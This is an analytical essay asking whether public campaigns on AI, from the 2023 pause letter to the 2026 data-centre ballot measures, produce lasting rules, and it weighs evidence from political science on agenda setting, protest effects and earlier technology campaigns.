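# Do public campaigns change AI policy, or only win attention?

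## Campaigns, rules and what counts as lasting change

Since 2013 campaigners have sought rules on artificial intelligence (AI) by appealing to the public through open letters, marches, boycotts, strikes and ballot measures. Their results vary widely. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published a letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the companies continued training. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI. Voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

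The signatories were asking a handful of companies to voluntarily give up what they were competing over, while the voters had the legal power to decide about land near their own homes. The difference in results is therefore not enough to conclude that ballots work and letters don't. Any answer to whether campaigns change AI policy has to account for differences like these, which requires defining some terms.

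### Who campaigns, and for what kind of rule

A public campaign is an organised effort to change a rule by reaching people other than the officials or executives who decide it, through media, protest, petition, boycott or the ballot. Inside work seeks to change the same rules by dealing directly with those decision-makers, through drafting text, briefing staff, lobbying or giving expert advice. The pause letter was a public campaign. The Future of Life Institute, which was behind the letter, did inside work when Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, invited it in October 2023 to give selected senators its views on AI regulation. Because the two came within seven months of each other, it is hard to tell whether the letter led to the invitation or Schumer's office would have invited the institute anyway.

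The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded in 2014, produces open letters and short films and advocates for policy in Washington, Brussels and at the United Nations. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research non-profit, reached the general public in May 2023 with a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ControlAI, a London non-profit, campaigns for limits on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) through public messaging and briefings for legislators. PauseAI, which the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in Utrecht in May 2023, holds demonstrations calling for a halt to training the most powerful general AI systems until someone knows how to build them safely. Stop AI, an Oakland group formed in 2024, wants a ban on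 artificial general intelligence, and police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

According to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), citizens rather than elected officials first introduced more than half of the November data-centre measures. Citizens' initiatives are unusual because the public also makes the decision. Nearly every other AI rule needs a legislature, agency, court or company's management to act.

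Rules can be formal or informal. A formal rule, such as a statute, regulation, court order or treaty, has legal force. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that one Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. An informal rule, such as a company pledge, voluntary accord or industry norm, has no legal force. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* describes the "ratepayer protection pledge", in which technology companies, state governors and utilities promised, at President Trump's urging, that data centres would pay their own way. Informal rules are usually quicker to get and easier to drop, because a company can withdraw a pledge with a blog post, while a legislature needs a majority to repeal a statute.

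### The outcome ladder

Five steps lie between a headline and a lasting rule:

1. Attention: news coverage, searches, signatures or turnout rise above their usual level.
2. Agenda: someone with the power to make the rule takes it up, for instance by holding a hearing, introducing a bill or opening a company review.
3. Adoption: the legislature enacts the bill, the voters approve the measure, or the company publishes the promise.
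4. Entry into force: the start date arrives and the duty binds. For an informal rule, the company begins to do what it promised.
5. Survival: the rule proves durable.

Political scientists distinguish between agenda setting, policy adoption and results because many issues reach a government's agenda and never become policy, and adopted policies can still miss their intended results. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews half a century of research on why this happens.

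The ladder records how far a campaign got, but it doesn't explain how rules come about, since inside work can get a rule adopted with almost no outside attention. It also leaves out a rule's effects after adoption, which can be slight. Tom's Hardware reports more than 300 local data-centre bans across the United States, which have delayed three developments. If that is right, campaigners have won adoption hundreds of times with almost no effect on construction.

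Whether a campaign counts as a success also depends on which of its demands is judged. The pause letter's main demand was never adopted, but its signatories also wanted more regulation, independent audits, tracking of large pools of computing power and public money for safety research. A law that provided one of these would be a partial success. Almost all campaigns fail if they are judged only by their boldest demand. Campaigners are more prone to the opposite mistake of claiming credit for any later rule that resembles one of their demands.

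### When a rule counts as durable

A rule is durable if it is still in force, or people still follow it, two years after adoption. It also counts as durable if it has survived a serious attempt to repeal or weaken it. Deciding which attempts are serious takes some judgement, but a reasonable test is whether the attempt could have succeeded. Examples include a repeal bill that reaches a vote and a lawsuit that a judge decides on its merits.

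In December 2026, only rules from December 2024 or earlier can have lasted two years, and the Kansas ban cannot reach that mark until November 2028. A rule from 2026 can therefore qualify early only by surviving an attack, so its early result depends on what its opponents do. That result is provisional, because a young rule that survives one repeal attempt may lose to the next. A rule that burdens no one may also reach two years without being attacked, and so count as durable even though it has little value.

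Some campaigners try from the start to make their rules hard to undo. Only another public vote can reverse the Kansas ban, and National Law Review advises developers that ballot measures can be more durable than ordinances. It adds that state law often protects projects that already hold approvals, so a measure that is very hard to repeal may still not stop the project that prompted it.

### Ideas borrowed from political science and sociology

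Much of the debate over publicity goes back to *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), in which Anthony Downs argued that American attention to a domestic problem tends to pass through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". In the pre-problem stage, conditions are bad, often at their worst, and some experts may be alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Dramatic events then alarm the public, who also become euphorically confident that somebody can fix the problem soon. In the third stage, people realise that a real solution takes money and sacrifice, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the harm. Interest then declines as some people grow discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the problem, and others get bored, usually just as a newer issue is taking off. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals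 of interest.

Downs argued that public attention fades, but he also wrote that the institutions, programmes and policies governments create while it is high "almost always persist" afterwards. On his account, a brief burst of publicity can produce lasting change if governments act before it ends.

Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, pointed out that Downs never made clear whether government acts before or after the public realises the cost of solving the problem. The order matters because, if government acts first, public enthusiasm has already produced agencies and programmes that do not dissolve by themselves when interest drops.

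Peters and Hogwood then tested the cycle against 2,071 changes in the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade of activity, and the peaks came during the height of public concern or just after it. In areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before. This fits Downs's claim that some effects last after public attention fades, though a count of new, merged and abolished agencies is a rough proxy and doesn't measure how strict their rules were. Environmental policy, the case Downs built his theory on, peaked in the 1970s, at the very end of the data, so Peters and Hogwood couldn't compare activity before and after its peak.

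They also classified what happens to a new body afterwards. Government may maintain it, terminate it, or replace it with another body that does similar work. They called this last outcome succession and found it more common than inactivity. The same distinction helps with laws. When a legislature replaces one AI law with another, it matters whether the original duty carried over.

Downs expected only some problems to go through the issue-attention cycle, namely those that hurt a minority far more than the majority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not intrinsically exciting. By that standard, fear of a future AI catastrophe looks likely to fade between dramatic events, because nobody is suffering from it yet. Concern about electricity bills may last longer, because a household that blames a data centre for its bill is reminded every month.

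Discussions of when policy changes usually borrow their terms from John Kingdon's 1984 book. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises his account of three largely independent streams: problems competing for attention, policy proposals under development, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A policy window opens briefly when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and willing politicians coincide. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who spend time, energy and money on joining the three. Most windows close unused. Attention can move on before anyone has drafted a solution from scratch, so a proposal usually has to exist before the window opens.

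Later scholars split the policy window in two, as Signé recounts. An agenda window produces a proposal, and a decision window, where vetoes and party numbers matter, determines whether the proposal becomes policy. A campaign could help open one and be useless in the other. As DeLeo and colleagues concede, researchers have often applied the framework without defining or measuring its terms consistently. In hindsight, one can find a window behind almost any law, so finding one is poor evidence that a campaign mattered. The framework is still useful for asking who had what ready, and when.

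A window often opens because of a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm or failure, such as an oil spill, that draws public and official attention to a problem. The political scientist Thomas Birkland found, in work that Signé reviews, that the effect of such events depends on whether the public already cares, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, also stresses that focusing events work differently in different periods and policy areas. Birkland's finding about organised groups suggests that campaigners can do useful work years before anything goes wrong, by getting such groups ready. It also means that an accident and a campaign can both be causes of the same law.

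A radical group can raise or lower support for moderate groups in the same movement, which is called the radical flank effect. In the US civil rights movement, the rise of radical Black organisations coincided with more white donations to moderate ones such as the NAACP. But extreme tactics can also put people off. In *The Radical Flank* (Dasch and colleagues, 2024), participants read an invented newspaper article about a movement that was entirely nonviolent, entirely violent, or mixed. In the British version, about a dispute over a university's cuts to sustainable catering (485 participants), a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the American version, about an anti-fracking movement (455 participants), it lowered support for the radicals instead. The obvious pair in AI is Stop AI and PauseAI, but two experiments on catering and fracking are weak evidence of how one affects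 support for the other.

### Whether the campaign caused the rule

A rule that follows a campaign might have passed without it. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for the European Union's AI Act to cover general systems such as GPT-4, and the Act does cover them. But legislators were negotiating the text while ChatGPT was spreading among their own voters, and they might have covered these systems without the lobbying. It is just as hard to tell whether a campaign failed. California's governor vetoed one AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later. Judged by the veto alone, the campaign for SB 1047 failed, but the fight over that bill may well have shaped SB 53.

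Timing is the easiest evidence to collect. If officials had settled on a rule before the campaign began, the campaign did not persuade them. If the campaign came first, that is weaker evidence of influence, because a single incident can stir the public and the legislature at once. Schiff (2024) examined whether public attention to AI on social media shapes the agenda of the US Congress. According to Signé, public attention led policymakers' attention only when people discussed AI's economic side. Discussion of its ethical implications had no such influence, even though policymakers were themselves paying more attention to ethics. If the finding holds up, it should worry campaigners whose case is mainly moral. However, the study covers only the agenda and does not show whether public attention affects which policies are adopted.

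Officials' accounts give better evidence of motive. A sponsor may explain where a clause came from, or the text of a bill may match a campaign's draft. But everyone involved has a reason to slant their account. Politicians like to credit their voters and dislike admitting that pressure moved them, and campaigners need to keep their donors. Statements made before anyone was assigning credit deserve more weight, as do admissions by opponents.

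Comparison cases should be places that resemble each other except that one had a campaign and the other did not. The November votes don't provide good comparisons, even though they involved dozens of towns and one kind of issue. Nearly all the measures went the same way, so there are hardly any defeats to learn from. Towns without a measure aren't a fair control group either, because residents are most likely to start a petition where opposition is already strong.

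Experiments avoid that problem because they assign articles to residents at random, so residents' prior feelings don't bias the comparison. But they measure a narrower set of outcomes. Dasch and colleagues recorded people's intentions to take part and to donate, which are only indirectly related to a legislature's vote, and even less directly to whether a law survives a repeal fight two years later. Researchers can't randomly assign protest movements to parliaments, so the evidence on whether policies are adopted and survive comes mostly from case histories. Causal claims based on those histories depend on the quality of the dates and testimony behind them.

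## The view that publicity fades before rules are written

Some people who study protest doubt that publicity can change a law. *It Takes More Than Mass Protests to Drive Change* (Waikar, 2019) quotes Sarah Soule, a Stanford professor who works on social movements, about Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protests against economic inequality. Soule says the protesters mobilised a lot of people and got their point across, but she sees no real change from it.

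The same doubt about AI campaigns rests on several linked claims. News outlets need something new to report, so coverage drops once a story stops developing. Many people say AI worries them but few vote on it, so politicians lose little by dropping the issue. Drafting a law takes longer than the coverage lasts, and the companies it would regulate stay involved throughout. While public interest is high, officials can respond with a hearing, a summit or a non-binding pledge. No single one of these problems would be enough to defeat a campaign. Slow drafting, for example, wouldn't matter much if voters kept punishing inaction.

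### Why interest runs out

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes research which found that English-language news coverage of generative AI spikes around technical breakthroughs and policy debates. Stories about regulation and security spike at the same times. A floor fight over a bill can therefore revive coverage, but the months of committee work before it usually won't.

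Politicians may also contribute little to the coverage. Bruinsma and colleagues searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians wrote 14. But Sweden gets most of its AI rules from the European Union, so its politicians had less reason to write about them than politicians in Washington or Brussels.

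Polls can mislead campaigners about how much pressure they can put on politicians. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 post by the head of the AI safety think tank CeSIA, distinguishes the concern people express when pollsters ask about AI from the concern they raise unprompted. The first kind is rising, but AI barely appears in most general polls of voters' priorities, and it comes up far less than inflation, immigration or health care during elections. Voters who want strict AI rules can still choose a candidate based on prices, and candidates know this. Unprompted concern is climbing fast from its low base, according to the post, so this part of the argument may not hold for long.

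The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament passed it in March 2024. ChatGPT came out roughly halfway through, so legislators already had a draft to amend when the public started paying attention. Without a draft, campaigners would have had to hold people's interest for years, through the decline that Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts.

### Hearings are easier to win than votes

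*The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) reviews the research and concludes that protest has its greatest influence on the agenda.

One study they rely on is Soule and King's 2006 article on the stages of the Equal Rights Amendment's progress between 1972 and 1982. The amendment would have written equality of the sexes into the US Constitution. According to the University of Washington, the House approved it by 354 votes to 24 in October 1971 and the Senate by 84 to 8 the following March. Twenty-two states ratified it within a year. Then ratification slowed, and in 1982 the amendment failed, three states short of the 38 it needed.

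King, Cornwall and Dahlin (2005), in *Winning Woman Suffrage One Step at a Time*, explain this pattern by what they call legislative logic. Each stage of lawmaking has stricter rules and greater consequences than the one before it. Introducing a bill commits a legislator to very little, so a movement can get that far fairly easily. A final vote may change the law, so legislators who helped earlier may withdraw their support. By then the movement may also have used up its money and volunteers meeting the stricter requirements. King and colleagues tested this on state bills to give women the vote. Suffragists did get legislators to take up the issue, but differences in the movement's tactics and organisation mattered less once a bill reached a vote.

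The conditions that help a movement grow may also differ from those that help it win. *Signals or Mixed Signals*, by Cornwall, King and colleagues, modelled separately whether a state had a suffrage organisation in a given year and whether a bill then passed one house of the legislature. Amenta and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the movement had no effect in the states where it had mobilised. The proposed reason is that conditions in those states favoured organising but not influence. If the same holds for AI, a company scandal could draw people to a march without changing any committee votes.

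These studies may understate the effect of movements. Movements matter most before a bill reaches a vote, and the weakest campaigns fail at that stage, so they drop out of the comparison. The remaining campaigns may be too similar for their differences to show up in the votes, even if none of the bills would have reached a vote without a movement.

Public opinion can matter at the final vote too. ICPSR's *A unique look at why the Equal Rights Amendment failed* describes a 2025 study in which the political scientist J. M. Strickland combined lobbyist registrations from 374 legislative sessions with 6,952 votes by state legislators. Strickland found that changes in public support for the amendment led to partisan differences in how legislators voted. Such influence may not help a campaign that needs votes from both parties.

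Some movements are better at recruiting members than at influencing legislation. The Townsend Plan, a campaign for old-age pensions, gained almost a million members very quickly in 1934. Yet Amenta and colleagues report that it could not present coherent testimony to Congress, and that the leaders who recruited members were often at odds with its understaffed lobbyists in Washington. Its famous demand of $200 a month for the elderly attracted supporters, but opponents then used the figure to turn the public against the movement's actual bill, which offered less. The pause letter ran a similar risk by putting its modest demands in the same document as its call for a pause.

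AI policy also involves large material resources and military matters. Amenta and colleagues associate both with movements failing, partly because powerful opponents are more likely to get involved.

### Whether talk about AI reaches legislators

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) offers the most direct evidence on AI. Schiff collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used keyword lists to sort them by whether they discussed innovation, ethics or competition with other countries, mainly China, and then tested whether weekly changes in messages from the public, Congress or the newspaper predicted changes in messages from the others.

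In a week when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, a typical-sized fluctuation, members of Congress tweeted about AI 22.4 per cent more than usual. That is about one and a half extra tweets, from a usual total of fewer than seven a week for the whole of Congress. Congress's influence on public tweeting was much weaker, at 2.4 per cent.

Public tweets about ethics were associated with a 13.1 per cent rise in congressional tweets about ethics, but members posted only about two of these a week, so the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The study therefore did not find an effect, but it did not rule one out. Ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half in three years, and public tweets were probably not the main cause.

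People who used the hashtag #AI before ChatGPT were not representative of voters, and most were not taking part in a campaign. Only about 5 per cent of their tweets were about ethics. Schiff also warns that an outside event could have prompted both the public and Congress to tweet.

Schiff and Schiff avoided that last problem with a field experiment in which they emailed US state legislators about AI. But they measured engagement with the emails, and a legislator can engage with an email and still vote against the bill it promotes.

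### Who stays when the public leaves

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, which cites the count, 84 of the meetings were with industry (ten of them with Google), 12 with civil society and one with academics.

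A count of meetings doesn't measure influence. Companies disagree with one another about regulation, and an official may meet a company in order to question it. The group that counted the meetings also takes a side in the dispute. Still, in 2023, when AI was in the news and the text of the AI Act was not yet final, industry had seven times as many meetings as civil society. If publicity evened out access, it should have done so then. But without figures for quieter years, it's impossible to tell whether the gap would have been wider with less publicity.

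Campaigners have few people to send. The CeSIA post estimates that roughly 45 non-technical organisations and 500 people work on AI safety governance worldwide. By comparison, the United Nations climate body has admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers. The post also estimates that the United States has about 3.6 AI governance researchers for every advocate. Its author acknowledges an interest in making this case, since CeSIA does advocacy.

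Campaigners can also change their message when they address officials. About ten civil-society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, made a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk. They hoped the text would gain them access to officials, and worried that officials would stop reading if it named a danger those officials did not believe in. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission. CeSIA also searched the 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI and found "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A word search misses submissions that describe the same danger in other words, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the extinction warnings of 2023 had little place in the formal discussion.

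### Cheap answers to a peak

Amenta and colleagues note that a movement may win only a one-time symbolic benefit, designed mainly to reassure voters or other bystanders. Such concessions can reduce the pressure for further action. An official who expects public interest to pass has good reason to choose the response that is easiest now. A hearing or a summit gives reporters an ending for their story and worried people a reason to think somebody is dealing with the problem. Campaigners who come back for a statute then have to explain to an audience that has lost interest why the first response was not enough.

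Consulting the public can serve the same purpose. Schiff discusses "participation-washing", a term coined by Sloane and colleagues in 2020, and the worry that officials or interest groups may invite the public to take part as a signal, so that they can avoid more extensive measures.

It is hard to prove that a concession reduced public pressure. Interest usually falls after a peak, so a fall after a summit might have happened anyway. Better evidence would be officials citing the summit as their reason for rejecting a bill, or supporters telling a campaign that they had stopped giving because the matter seemed settled. Some concessions clearly fail to calm people, as when voters backed nearly all the data-centre measures in November 2026 despite the ratepayer protection pledge. A promise probably works best on people who can't check whether anyone is keeping it, and households can check this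 one against their electricity bills.

### A place on the agenda may come first

Defenders of campaigns can accept nearly all of this evidence and still reject the conclusion, because a bill has to reach the agenda before it can pass. Suppose a campaign raises a bill's chance of a hearing from 10 to 20 per cent but does nothing after that, and one in four bills that get a hearing become law. The bill's chance of becoming law still doubles, from 2.5 to 5 per cent, but someone who studied only the final votes would find that the campaign had no effect. This calculation assumes that the extra bills are as likely to pass after a hearing as the others. A campaign that forces hopeless bills onto the agenda would gain less.

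Some evidence supports the links in this argument. Amenta and colleagues cite Olzak and Soule's finding that environmental protest influenced congressional hearings, and other research associates such hearings with later policy action. Amenta and colleagues also examined 45 articles, published between 2001 and 2009, on 54 movements or movement organisations. All but four of the 54 were positively linked to at least one political outcome, which would be surprising if movements won only attention.

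That total overstates the influence of small movements, however. In studies of the three most prominent American movements (labour, Black civil rights and feminism), 3 of 24 analyses found weak influence or none. In studies of other movements, 13 of 30 analyses did, including one that found negative influence. AI campaigners belong in this second group. Journals may also prefer to publish studies that find an effect.

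A campaign's effect on policy is hard to judge early. Supporters first introduced the Equal Rights Amendment in 1923, and anyone who judged the campaign after two years, or even forty, would have missed its victory in Congress. But the same defense could be made of any campaign that hasn't yet succeeded, so defenders also need to point to signs of progress, such as a sponsor returning with a revised bill, as happened in California after the veto of SB 1047. The CeSIA post counts 40 current members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Members drop out of this count only when they leave office, so it can't show whether their interest lasted. The post's author thinks only about three would push for safety if doing so hurt them.

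Someone also has to keep working on the issue between the hearing and the vote. Soule and Scott Ganz studied House hearings on species and forest protection from 1988 to 2014, and Waikar reports that environmental groups had more influence at the later stages of policymaking than other interest groups did. They gained that influence through expert testimony, which is work done inside the legislature. Soule's explanation is that such groups first show legislators what constituents care about, then supply the expertise to act on it. If that holds for AI, a campaign with nobody ready to testify wastes much of the attention it wins.

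Campaigns can also influence policy through elections. Amenta and colleagues observe that politicians fear losing their seats much more than having a movement occupy their offices. Despite its trouble with testimony, the Townsend Plan endorsed candidates for Congress, and the winners significantly increased spending on old-age programmes.

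## The view that public pressure makes rules possible

Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, argues in *Overton window shift amnesia* that campaigns change laws by first changing what people can say without sounding extreme. The Overton window is the range of ideas that a society finds acceptable at a given time. An idea such as same-sex marriage starts outside the window and moves in as campaigners keep pressing it, until most people take it for granted. By then, she writes, most of them have forgotten they ever felt differently. She remembers almost nobody older than her supporting gay marriage in 2000.

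When Elmore began organising, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was all but impossible. The idea had polled well after the 2023 pause letter, but they thought voters gave it little weight and that talk of extinction was too weird for a mass movement. About three years later, she writes that Americans rank AI danger above abortion and guns, and that former senator Mitt Romney has called extinction risk from AI an urgent national priority. She also counts the White House's use of export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable model as a partial pause.

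All this is evidence that the conversation about AI changed, but AI systems also improved enormously in those three years, and Elmore doesn't separate the effect of that progress from her movement's. Her polling claim also fits poorly with the CeSIA post's observation that few voters raise AI unprompted. But if she is right about forgetting, officials who changed their minds won't remember doing so, and their later accounts will understate what campaigns did.

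Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* adds a more practical argument. Advocates working inside government helped win President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act. President Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to delay and weaken the Act. Supporters of mass campaigning can reasonably argue that these rules had few defenders because few voters had heard of them. Their case would be stronger if they could show that rules with public support survive more often.

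### Three routes from a crowd to a rule

Campaigners make three different claims about how pressure produces rules. The first is that protest makes people give an issue more weight, without necessarily changing what they think about it. Felix De Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, told Transformer that a pause is already popular and that the group's job is to turn that popularity into action. The second is that officials act when they believe refusal could lose them their seats. The third is that pressure helps in bargaining, because an adviser who wants a modest rule can warn a minister or a company that, if they reject it, an angrier public may force a harsher one on them.

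A campaign can succeed on one of these routes and fail on the others. It can get wide press coverage without putting any politician's seat at risk, as the critics in the previous section point out. Bargaining can work without a majority, but it needs an insider with a milder proposal ready and a threat that the other side believes.

Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand home insulation, may be an example of the bargaining route. The public disliked its tactics, and the group said it had not achieved its goals. But Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, credits it with drawing much more attention to insulation, and Transformer reports that more moderate groups then gained influence and won policy changes. Greater attention alone could have led to much the same sequence, so the sequence can't show that anyone used the roadblocks as a threat in a negotiation.

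### Using rain to measure a rally

Rallies, like the data-centre petitions, tend to be largest where support is already strong, so comparing their size with later votes is weak evidence of their effect. Surveys taken before and after a protest have problems too, and in *Protest movements*, Social Change Lab gave its own British surveys of this kind one star, its lowest weighting.

Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, got round the problem with the weather. They studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing taxes. Rain keeps people at home whatever their politics, so it changed the size of some rallies more or less at random. The method works as follows:

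1. Choose a protest with a date that organisers fixed in advance. Nobody could move Tax Day to suit the local forecast.
2. Compare counties with a similar historical chance of rain. Places where it often rains differ from dry places in other ways, so the researchers used April weather from 1980 to 2008 to account for this.
3. Check that the rain fell on politically similar places. Counties that had at least 0.1 inch of rain on the day had voted much like the others in 2008.
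4. Measure how many people the rain kept away. It cut attendance by 0.082 per cent of a county's population, which is about half of the average turnout of 0.16 per cent.
5. Compare what happened later in the rainy and dry counties.
6. Divide the later difference by the difference in attendance, which gives the effect of each extra protester.

The last step is a simple fraction:

effect per protester = (outcome in dry counties − outcome in rainy counties) ÷ (attendance in dry counties − attendance in rainy counties)

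By 2010, the share of residents who had signed up as local Tea Party organisers was 0.0077 percentage points higher in dry counties. Dividing this by 0.082, the corresponding difference for protesters, gives about nine additional organisers for every hundred additional protesters.

This division is valid only if rain affected later events solely by reducing attendance. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge two ways that could be false. A wet rally may leave the people who attend less enthusiastic, and the weather may directly affect whether reporters cover it. In either case, the comparison between rainy and dry counties is still valid, but it measures the effect of a good rally as a whole, and the figure per protester is less reliable.

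The effects lasted well beyond the day. Good weather in 2009 roughly doubled attendance at the rallies a year later, and raised donations to a Tea Party fund by 16 per cent in 2009 and 14 per cent in 2010. In the 2010 elections for the House of Representatives, an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the share of residents who had protested raised the Republican share of the vote by 1.9 points. That effect is large, but 0.1 points is also a large increase in protesters, equal to more than half of an average turnout. Sitting members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts, and Democrats were more likely to retire where the weather had been dry. The researchers checked their results by repeating the analysis with rain on other dates from 1980 to 2008, when there were no rallies, and no date produced a cumulative effect as large.

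These results support the claim about votes. Madestam and colleagues conclude that the rallies changed minds and brought together people who then organised locally. Politicians were not just learning from the size of the crowds what voters already thought, because rain can keep a crowd small whatever local opinion is. A politician who misread a small crowd would also have corrected the mistake as polls and letters came in, but the effect on members of Congress did not shrink over time. After the first protests, much of the movement's effort went into fundraising and building local groups, follow-up that the Townsend Plan managed in elections and Occupy Wall Street mostly lacked.

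AI campaigners would struggle to repeat this. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended the Tax Day rallies, while Elmore has said that PauseAI US's protests are often very small. The Tea Party also worked mainly through one party, and De Simone is determined to keep AI from dividing the parties as climate change did. A bipartisan movement may find it easier to win a majority for a bill, but it has no obvious party to reward with its votes. The study measures votes and general conservatism in Congress, so it can't show whether a rally helps pass a particular law.

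### Protest and public concern in the 1960s

The best evidence on salience comes from the American civil rights movement. In December 1962 about 5 per cent of Americans called civil rights the country's most important problem. By mid-1963 the figure had reached 48 per cent, and it then fell almost as fast. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) used front-page headlines, opinion polls, speeches in Congress and county election results to examine whether Black-led protest produced such changes. According to Inkstick's *The Power of Protest Part I*, both headlines and public concern rose and fell with the level of protest. Activists often held protests in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news.

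Concern declined rapidly after 1963, which fits the view that publicity fades. But Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964, soon enough after the peak that a short burst of concern could have helped, as Downs's account allows.

Wasow found that nonviolent protest, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters, drew coverage sympathetic to civil rights. Such protest was associated with a rise of 1.6 to 2.5 per cent in the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties. When protesters were violent, the coverage focused on riots and disorder. In 1968 that violence probably moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans, and it may have decided the presidential election. Protest can therefore draw more attention to an issue while making the rule that protesters want less likely.

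The estimate for violence has the firmer basis. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968 to isolate the effect of the unrest that followed Martin Luther King Jr.'s assassination, much as Madestam and colleagues did with rallies. The estimate for nonviolent protest relies on comparing changes within counties and matching similar counties, so unmeasured local differences could still explain part of it. The political scientist Ryan Enos, quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, also warns against applying either result directly to the present. The riots came near a peak of racial tension and were far more destructive than recent unrest. PauseAI bars its members from illegal activity, so its supporters have more reason to look at the nonviolent estimate, but they should not expect coverage on the scale of 1963.

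### Campaigns against earlier technologies

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, looked for cases in which protest had helped to restrain a technology, counting public advocacy such as open letters as protest. For each one, Harrison estimated how much protest had raised the chance of the outcome:

| Campaign | Outcome | Added chance, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction Rebellion, Britain | Stronger climate targets in 2019 | 40–70 |
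| Letter against SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight | End of the experiment | 30–60 |
| Genetically modified (GM) crops, Europe | Halt to new approvals in the late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Nuclear freeze, United States | Reagan's move towards arms control | 20–40 |
| Nuclear freeze, United States | Later arms treaties | 5–15 |
| Letter against SPICE, a British experiment of the same kind | End of the experiment | 10–30 |
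| Nuclear power, Germany | Phase-out from 2011 to 2023 | 10–30 |
| CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer | National bans in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| CFCs | Stricter international rules from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Nuclear tests, Kazakhstan | Surrender of its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Nuclear weapons, Sweden | End of its weapons programme | 1–15 |

These figures are Harrison's estimates, based on judgement. Harrison spent only a few hours on most of the cases, though far longer on GM crops, and discloses having taken part in AI protests. The figures were first calculated by subtracting the chance of success without protest from 100 per cent, but a reader pointed out that this treats success as certain once people protest. Harrison now compares the chance of success with and without protest, which is the right comparison, but nobody can observe either number. The ranking of the cases is probably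 more reliable than the numbers. For example, SCoPEx's advisers put a planned test on hold about a month after the letter against it, while SPICE's lead scientist blamed its cancellation on a conflict of interest, and Harrison rates protest as more influential in the SCoPEx case.

The campaign against GM crops is the most encouraging comparison for AI campaigners, because no disaster preceded it. The crops reached Europe in March 1996, during the mad cow disease scare, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep the following February. Neither event had anything to do with the safety of GM food, but coverage of the crops grew and became more hostile. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain and from 46 to 65 per cent in France. Several governments, some including Green parties, imposed their own bans from 1997. Campaigners also pressed supermarkets,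 and the major chains had dropped GM ingredients by the spring of 1999. That June, five countries refused to approve any new GM crop, which blocked approvals across the EU.

Companies then came to support common European rules because the alternative was a patchwork of national ones. That is fairly good evidence for the bargaining route, since the companies disliked the common rules but found the existing national ones worse. The restrictions also had lasting effects. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on less than 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Harrison agrees with critics that Europe over-regulated the crops, so pressure can evidently win a lasting rule even when the fear behind it is mistaken.

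The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s called for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. It collected several million signatures, won referendums in nine states and got a resolution through the House. President Reagan at first suggested that the Soviets had manipulated the protesters, and later told them he was with them. In 1983 he privately told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. That remark links his thinking to domestic pressure. But the treaties of 1987 and 1991 reduced particular classes of weapons and did not impose the freeze. They also needed Soviet agreement, which helps explain why Harrison gives protest less credit for them than for Reagan's change of position.

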